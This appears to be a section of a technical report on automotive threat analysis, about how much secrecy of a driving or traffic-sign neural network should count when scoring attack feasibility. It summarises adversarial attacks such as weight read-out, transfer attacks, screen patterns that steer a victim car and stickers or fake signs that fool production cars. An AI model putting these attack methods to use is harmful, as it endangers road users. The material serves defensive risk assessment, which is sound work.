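Part of a model may have been public before its maker started work on it, and that part is not secret even if the maker marks the whole file strictly confidential. For example, the automated-driving research model Trajectory-guided Control Prediction (TCP) processes camera images with a ResNet-34, a published design with freely available pretrained weights. SimLingo, another research model for automated driving, builds on InternVL2-1B, an open model for images and text. It adapts the language component by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the published weights unchanged and adds a small trained correction to them. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 16 has 32,000 new numbers, about 3 percent as many as the original.

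A public backbone also makes the private layers easier to extract. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on models that combine a public backbone with a private final layer. The attacker can run the backbone on their own computer, so only the final layer is unknown. For a recogniser with 512 features, each class has 512 weights and one offset, and every list of raw scores gives one equation per class, so about 513 suitable images would be enough to solve for all the classes. This works only if the maker left the backbone unchanged and the device returns raw scores, and a car camera probably meets neither condition.

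Knowing which pretrained model the target was built from helps an attacker choose a surrogate, even without the private part, since attacks in the deepfake study transferred better between detectors with the same pretraining. The attacker may not need to guess the pretrained model, because the developer may name it in a paper or a licence notice.

### Attacking one version with a copy of another

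Makers update their networks, so an attacker who extracts the weights from a scrapped car may get an old version. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attacks built on one version of a driving model work on others. In the attack, a car with a screen on its back drives about 12 metres ahead of a self-driving car, the victim. The screen shows patterns computed to make the victim's model steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear camera records the victim's response, and software uses it to pick the next pattern, gradually leading the victim along a route the attacker has chosen.

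In the CARLA driving simulator, patterns computed with the target's own weights brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, for both TCP and SimLingo. Sun and colleagues then computed patterns on one version of TCP and tried them on two others, which had different layer sizes and a different design for the steering outputs. They had trained one of these two further on another dataset. The table gives percentages for four routes.

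| Measure | Target | Route 13 | Route 20 | Route 58 | Route 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the attacker's route completed | First | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Second | 100 | 89 | 100 | 79 |
| Pattern changes followed by steering in the intended direction | First | 100 | 85 | 89 | 73 |
| | Second | 72 | 76 | 71 | 73 |

The accompanying text mentions only the 100 percent figure for route completion. The steering figures are less impressive than they look, because a random response would go in the intended direction about half the time. The route figures include the stretch before the first junction, which the car would have driven anyway. But the victim still completed the attacker's route, which required wrong turns, on six of the eight runs.

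All three versions of TCP use a ResNet-34 backbone, so the test is weak evidence about surrogates unrelated to the target. It better represents an attacker who has last year's software. Sun and colleagues also fooled a small robot car with patterns on a phone screen, but did not test different versions on it. If the simulated result holds for real cars, an update would not fully restore the secrecy that a maker lost when someone extracted the previous version.

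### Suppliers and staff

A carmaker shares its secrets with other firms. One company may build the camera, another supply the chip, and others label the training images or host the training computers. Breier and Hou note that many vehicle makers do not control the chips their suppliers use, and that the suppliers rely on the chipmaker's security. An access list at the carmaker therefore covers only some of the people who could leak the model's weights.

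Time adds to the problem. Suppose n people or firms have access to a secret, each has an independent probability q of leaking it in any year, and the car is in use for T years. The probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^(nT).

If each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the details in any year, the chance of at least one leak over 15 years is about 7 percent with five people and 26 percent with twenty. The 0.1 percent figure is only illustrative, and real leaks are not independent, since one break-in at a supplier can expose everything it holds. But a maker that assigns a knowledge level for the whole life of a car should count everyone who will have access over that period, including those who later leave.

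Some model details leak more easily than others. An engineer who changes jobs may remember a detection threshold or the order of the preprocessing steps, but not 11 million weights. For the weights to leak, someone would have to copy them deliberately or leave them on a poorly protected server.

Some model details need to stay secret only while the model is in use. Carlini and colleagues published the widths of ada and babbage because OpenAI had retired those models, but withheld the widths of the gpt-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. A cloud provider can switch off an old model within a few years, but a carmaker may have to support its models for much longer.

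### How well protective measures work

Hardware protection delays a read-out, but the published attacks suggest that the delay is short. The instrument cluster's access check held for about three days, and researchers published their attack on the 2019 control unit a year after its manufacture. Breier and Hou don't accept the presence of a security module alone as evidence of resistance. Such modules mainly protect keys, and a camera usually runs its neural network on another processor.

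Encrypting the weights with a different key in each car helps little, because an attacker who obtains any one key gets the network that every car shares. To make the weights differ, the maker would have to train a separate variant for each customer or batch and test each one for safety. The TCP results suggest that this would give only partial protection. Further training may have made the second target somewhat harder to steer, but the victim still completed two of the four routes.

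A secret preprocessing step can also reduce an attack's success. Sun and colleagues added a filter that smooths unusually sharp detail in the camera image before it reaches TCP, and left the attack unchanged. The victim reached the attacker's destination on 9 of 14 routes, compared with 13 without the filter. On four of the five failed routes, though, it covered 98 or 99 percent of the distance, so the attack had almost succeeded. The attacker knew the network's weights but had not allowed for the filter, so the test roughly matches an attack on a system with a secret filter. A maker can't rely on keeping the filter secret, because it is part of the firmware. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that queries can reveal how a service prepares its inputs.

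Another approach, used by a defence called PubDef, is to train the network against attacks computed on public models. It aims to stop attacks built on the surrogates an outsider is most likely to use, not attacks by someone who has the target's own weights. The defence therefore depends on keeping those weights secret, and one successful read-out could undo it. Ordinary adversarial training also makes secrecy more valuable, as the test of hardened classifiers showed. A maker with a hardened network therefore has a better claim to points for secret weights, if it also has evidence that attackers cannot read them out.

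### What a carmaker can keep secret

Details leak in different ways from each part of the system, so a single level for the whole model would be misleading. The levels below are judgements for a camera sold in large numbers that attackers can buy.

| Item | Most likely way out | Plausible level over the car's life |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leak from the maker, a labelling firm or a data host | Confidential |
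| Weights | Read-out from a donor unit | Strictly confidential only while tests show that read-out protection holds; otherwise public |
| Preprocessing | Firmware read-out, or experiments on a bench | Restricted at first, then public |
| Detection thresholds | Bench measurements | Public |
| Sensor fusion logic | Firmware from several units, or road tests | Confidential at first, then restricted or public |

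The training data is the detail the maker is most likely to keep secret, because the images are not in the car. An extracted or copied network may reveal something about the images, but not the whole collection. But attackers can build a surrogate with their own photographs of the same signs, so even well-protected training data may add no points to the attack's rating.

Thresholds, at the other extreme, are easy to find. An attacker with a test bench can display a sign at different levels of contrast, repeatedly halving the range to find the point where the camera stops reporting the sign. This should take less than a day, even if camera noise makes repeated measurements necessary.

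Sensor fusion logic, which combines the camera's output with maps and other sensors, is harder to reconstruct. The code may be spread over several control units, and an attacker who extracts it still has to work out what it does. But the attacker may need to know only how the car behaves. The researchers who tested production cars discovered that the cars keep signs in memory by observing them from the outside. An attacker could similarly use a few altered signs on a private road to test whether a car gives its map priority over its camera.

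## One traffic-sign recogniser rated under each view

Suppose a carmaker sells a car whose front camera uses a neural network to recognise stop signs, and classes the network's weights as confidential. An attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, the camera fails to report the sign, and the car drives into a junction without braking. The carmaker rates this harm as severe. The scores that follow are illustrative but plausible for a camera that anyone can buy.

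### Scoring three attacks

| Factor | White-box attack with the carmaker's weights | Transfer attack from a public surrogate | Query attack on a purchased camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month, 4 | up to 1 month, 4 | up to 1 month, 4 |
| Specialist expertise | expert, 6 | proficient, 3 | expert, 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | confidential, 7 | public, 0 | public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy, 1 | easy, 1 | easy, 1 |
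| Equipment | standard, 0 | standard, 0 | specialised, 4 |
| Sum and rating | 18, medium | 8, high | 15, medium |

The expertise scores follow the Joint Interpretation Library's smart-card guidance. Under it, a proficient attacker can follow an available procedure and adjust its documented settings, while an expert can adapt an attack to a particular target. The transfer attacker downloads the surrogate and the attack code, so proficient skill may be enough. The other two attacks need an expert, because someone with the stolen weights has to get the carmaker's software format running and rebuild the preprocessing, and the query attacker has to adapt a search method to the camera. If the transfer attack also needed an expert, it would total 11 and still rate high.

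All three attackers have to reach the road sign, which adds 1 point for window of opportunity. Breier and Hou cite industry criticism that analysts interpret this factor very differently. An analyst who thought access to the sign was moderately difficult would enter 4 points instead. That would raise the white-box attack's total to 21 and lower its feasibility rating to low, but leave the other two ratings unchanged.

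Elapsed time can change the result more. Computing one pattern took 27 minutes in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), so most of the month goes on preparation, printing and testing. If the work takes longer than a month, the time score rises from 4 to 17, and the transfer attack drops to low feasibility, with a total score of 21.

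The analyst also has to decide how to combine the steps of an attack. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a tool that uses language models to list and score attack paths. For consecutive steps, it takes the highest score on each factor. This works for expertise, because an expert can also do the easier steps, but it can understate time. If the query attacker spends three weeks building a test bench and two weeks searching for a sticker, the highest score for time is 4 and the total is 15. Scoring the combined five weeks gives 17 for time and a total of 28, which is very low feasibility. Adding the weeks is more accurate because elapsed time covers the whole attack.

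An attacker could also read the weights out of a purchased camera. Breier and Hou's reference values put defeating an access check at up to a month for an expert with specialised equipment. If the attacker can also compute the sticker within that month, the total is 15, the same as for the query attack. If the camera has an open debug port, reading out the weights takes only proficient skill and standard equipment. Computing the sticker is then the hardest part, and the total is 11, which is a high feasibility rating. The ratings below assume that the carmaker has checked the port and found it closed.

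### How the views rate the threat

The threat takes the rating of its most feasible path. The last two columns show that rating if tests confirm that the transfer attack works, and if tests show that it fails and the carmaker removes that path.

| How the analyst scores knowledge | White-box | Transfer | Query | Threat if transfer works | Threat if transfer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for secrecy on every path | 18 | 15 | 22 | Medium | Medium |
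| Public throughout | 11 | 8 | 15 | High | High |
| Each path scored for what it needs | 18 | 8 | 15 | High | Medium |

In the top row, the analyst classifies the model once and enters 7 points for every attack on it. The transfer attack then totals 15, although the attacker never uses anything from the carmaker's files. Supporters of points for secrecy do not have to score every attack this way. The smart-card guidance counts only information that the attack needs, so an analyst who followed it strictly would get the scores in the bottom row.

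If the analyst rates knowledge as public throughout, the result of the transfer attack test does not change the rating. Even without that attack, the white-box attack totals 11, because the analyst treats the weights as if anyone could download them. The threat stays high even when the real attacker would have to steal the weights or spend a month on queries. In this example, the carmaker's caution raises the feasibility rating by one band.

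Only the path-by-path rating depends on the test. If transfer fails, the easiest remaining attack is the query attack, at 15. The secrecy of the weights still matters, because if they were public, the white-box attack would total 11 and the threat would be high again. Classing the weights as restricted would be enough to prevent that, by raising the white-box total to 14, which is medium. Raising them to strictly confidential would not help the carmaker, because the query attack would stay at 15.

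The medium rating also depends on the 4 points for the query attacker's equipment. If the analyst rated the test bench as standard equipment, the threat would be high whether or not transfer works. The Joint Interpretation Library uses a purchase price of up to €10,000 as its guide for standard equipment, so a carmaker that wants the medium rating has to justify the equipment score as carefully as the knowledge score.

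### From feasibility to risk value

Yang and colleagues reproduce the standard's example matrix in full:

| Feasibility | Severe harm | Major harm | Moderate harm | Negligible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The missed stop sign therefore has a risk value of 4 if the analyst adds points for secrecy on every path, and 5 if the analyst treats knowledge as public on every path. If the analyst scores each path by the knowledge it requires, the value is 5 when transfer works and 4 when it fails. A carmaker that acts on values of 3 and above has to act in every case, so the choice of view affects only how urgently it treats the threat.

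The same is true if the harm is major, where the values are 4 and 3. If the harm is moderate, for instance because the camera only shows signs to the driver, high feasibility gives a value of 3 and medium gives 2. Whether the carmaker acts at all then depends on how secrecy is treated. Moderate harm with medium feasibility may be a common combination. Of the 101 threats to one vehicle network that Yang and colleagues show in the matrix, 17 had it. Any of these that were rated medium because of points for secrecy would reach a value of 3 without those points, and Yang and colleagues recommend penetration testing from that level.

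The standard's matrix does not consider whether the car would notice the attack. Ud din and Ahmed propose an extension that does:

R = 1 + I × F × E,

where I and F are numerical values for impact and feasibility, and E is the share of attacked samples that the best detector misses. For severe harm and high feasibility, I × F is 4, so an attack that nothing detects keeps the value of 5. Suppose the car compares the camera's output with a map and flags half of the images in which the camera misses the stop sign. The risk value then falls from 5 to 3, a larger drop than any choice between the three views produces here. However, the formula treats all alarms alike. One alarm 50 metres before the junction could prevent the crash, while a hundred alarms after the car has passed the sign would not.

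The choice of rating method can matter even more. Breier and Hou use the CVSS formula to calculate that any attack needing physical access scores at most 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91. Scores up to 1.05 mean very low feasibility, so the risk value for severe harm is 2, however the analyst treats secrecy. It is debatable whether putting a sticker on a road sign counts as physical access, because the attacker never touches the car. An analyst who decides that it does would rule out action on the missed stop sign without considering the network.

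### Deciding whether to strike out the transfer attack

The carmaker has to test the transfer attack on its own camera and for the particular harm. When Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs from four production cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed and two succeeded every time. For most of those cars, the results would be a reason to rule out the attacks they tried, but ruling them out for the car that missed the stop sign would be a serious mistake.

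Fake signs have worked much better. Ma and colleagues designed patterns that look like advertising or street art but that a camera detects as a traffic sign. They computed the patterns using YOLO v5, a public object detector, and tested them on two production cars from leading brands. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one car, a warning of children crossing. The team drove past each pattern ten times, with the pattern in front of the car or to the side, and cleared the car's memory of signs between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97 percent of all runs.

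The same camera could therefore have a medium rating for a hidden stop sign and a high rating for a false speed limit. The cars remember signs they have detected, which favours fake signs because they have to work only once. The distance at which a fake sign works also matters. In a driving simulator, the fake stop sign of Ma and colleagues caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Older patterns caused none, which they attribute mainly to the older patterns' shorter range, which left the car too little time to react.

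A few failed runs are weak evidence that an attack does not work. Wang and colleagues drove each combination three times. If a sticker had a 63 percent chance of working on each independent run, it would still fail three times in a row about one time in twenty. By the same standard, the success rate could still be as high as 26 percent after ten straight failures, and about 10 percent after thirty. Wang and colleagues explain that they could not do 30 or more outdoor runs for every combination. A carmaker with a test bench can do many more runs, although it still needs some drives to check how the whole car behaves.

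### Three changes to the case

The next table shows how changes to the example affect the attack concerned. The rating of the threat could still come from another path.

| Attack | Points for secrecy on every path | Public throughout | Scored for what it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack that needs the target's backbone | 15, medium | 8, high | 11, high |
| Copying a published sticker | 8, high | 1, high | 1, high |
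| Queries to a paid service without account bans | 18, medium | 11, high | 11, high |
| Queries to a paid service with account bans | 21, low | 14, medium | 14, medium |

Suppose the transfer attack works only if the surrogate has the same backbone as the camera's network, and the carmaker shares that detail only under non-disclosure agreements. The attack then needs restricted information, which adds 3 points and brings the total to 11. The rating is still high. If the attack also takes an expert, the total is 14, and the 3 points change the rating from high to medium. But an expert who can build a surrogate for every plausible backbone within the month doesn't need the restricted information, so the total drops back to 11 and the rating is high again.

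The analyst should also check whether the attack needs the backbone or a better method would work without it. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, an older attack computed on the detector YOLO v3 succeeded 98.6 percent of the time on that detector but only 0.5 to 20.4 percent on seven others. Their own attack, computed on YOLO v5, succeeded on 42 to 100 percent of images with the other seven detectors. An analyst who tried only the older attack might conclude that an attacker must know the target's design.

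Once someone publishes a working sticker, another attacker can print a copy and put it up within a day, without special skill or equipment. This attack scores 1 point in total, for access to the sign. Even if an analyst adds 7 points for secrecy, the total is only 8, so all three views give high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

The smart-card rules for repeating an attack support the score of 0 for knowledge. Breier and Hou make an exception if evidence shows that the attacker has to redo the analysis for each unit. That exception would not help this carmaker, because its cars all run the same network. If the carmaker relies on an update to stop the sticker from working, it has to test whether the update does so and allow for cars that have not yet received it.

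Suppose the target is a paid online service that recognises signs in photographs for mapmakers and returns only labels. Attackers cannot buy the device and read out the weights. The provider therefore has a better claim than the carmaker to points for secrecy on the white-box path, but a query attack does not need the weights.

If an expert takes up to a month and can easily open an account, the query attack totals 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11. The Joint Interpretation Library counts online services that an attack requires as equipment, but a few thousand queries cost far less than its €10,000 guide, so the equipment remains standard. If the provider detects suspicious queries and closes accounts, access becomes moderately difficult and the total rises to 14, which is medium feasibility. If the attacker can hardly keep an account open, access scores 10 and the total is 20, which is low feasibility.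 The provider can therefore make this attack less feasible by monitoring queries, but keeping the weights secret has no effect on its rating.

### What to ask before entering a level

Ud din and Ahmed justify their score of 0 by listing the design data that their lane-keeping attack does not need. An analyst can justify a rating for a sticker attack in a similar way, by listing everything the attacker uses and where it comes from. The list might include a downloaded surrogate model, public photographs of signs and a guess about how the camera crops its images. If nothing on the list has to come from the maker, the analyst can rate the required knowledge as public without further inquiry.

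The analyst should name the specific fact an attack requires, rather than "the model". Under the smart-card guidance, the level may vary with how detailed the design information is, and evaluators must judge this for each product. The camera's backbone may be public while its weights are confidential, and an attack that needs only the backbone should get no points for the weights.

The maker can test whether an attacker needs the secret fact by running the attack with it and then with the best replacement an outsider could obtain. If both versions work equally well, the knowledge level is public. If the replacement works but needs more attempts, the analyst should score the extra work under elapsed time or window of opportunity and still enter 0 for knowledge.

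The analyst asks who holds the fact, counting suppliers and contractors as well as the carmaker's own staff, as in a smart-card evaluation. A weights file that the whole perception team and an outside testing company can open does not qualify as strictly confidential.

Access records, contracts and a site audit can show that the maker controls its own copies of the network, but they are weak evidence that the copy in each camera is protected. The analyst therefore also needs results from attempts to read the weights out of a production unit. For a missed stop sign, the analyst would need reviewable test results rather than a supplier's summary under the rules of Breier and Hou, because the harm is severe and one successful read-out affects every car with the same network.

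Breier and Hou recommend recording the reasoning behind the rating as a cybersecurity claim, the standard's term for a documented reason to accept a risk, together with the assumptions that would make the maker reconsider if they no longer held. They would reopen the rating after a change in the design or in the attackers considered, a newly identified secret or security decision, or a published attack on the same family of components. For the camera, the list should also include a retrained network, a new supplier with access to the weights, and a new method of building surrogates.

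How much the analyst has to ask depends on the level the maker claims:

| Level | Questions for the maker |
|---|---|
| Public, 0 points | Can an outsider manage with downloads, a purchased camera or measurements? If so, no proof of secrecy is needed. |
| Restricted, 3 points | Has every outside holder signed a non-disclosure agreement? Could an attacker try all the likely values in the time already scored? |
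| Confidential, 7 points | Which teams have access, and who has audited them and the suppliers? Did attacks with varied surrogates fail? Did attempts to read the fact out of a camera fail? |
| Strictly confidential, 11 points | Who are the individuals with access? Could one of them copy the file unnoticed? |

The three views accept different parts of this procedure:

| Question | Points for secrecy on every path | Public by default | Each path scored for what it needs |
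|---|---|---|---|
| Which fact does the attack need? | Skipped, although the smart-card guidance requires it | Asked when the maker claims points | Asked for every path |
| Would a substitute serve? | Skipped | The maker has to show that none does | Tests decide |
| Who holds the fact? | Decides the level | Asked once substitutes have failed | Asked for paths that need the fact |
| What shows that it is protected? | Access controls, ideally with an audit | Access controls and read-out tests | Access controls and read-out tests |
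| What reopens the rating? | A leak or wider access | A leak, a read-out or a new attack | Any new or easier working path |

The views differ most when nobody has yet tested a substitute model. An analyst who gives points for secrecy on every path enters 7 for the camera and rates the threat medium. One who treats the knowledge as public by default enters 0 and rates it high. An analyst who scores each path by the knowledge it needs also rates the threat high if they keep the transfer attack on the list until tests rule it out. If they leave the attack off because nobody has shown that it works on this camera, they rate the threat medium without any evidence that the camera resists the attack.
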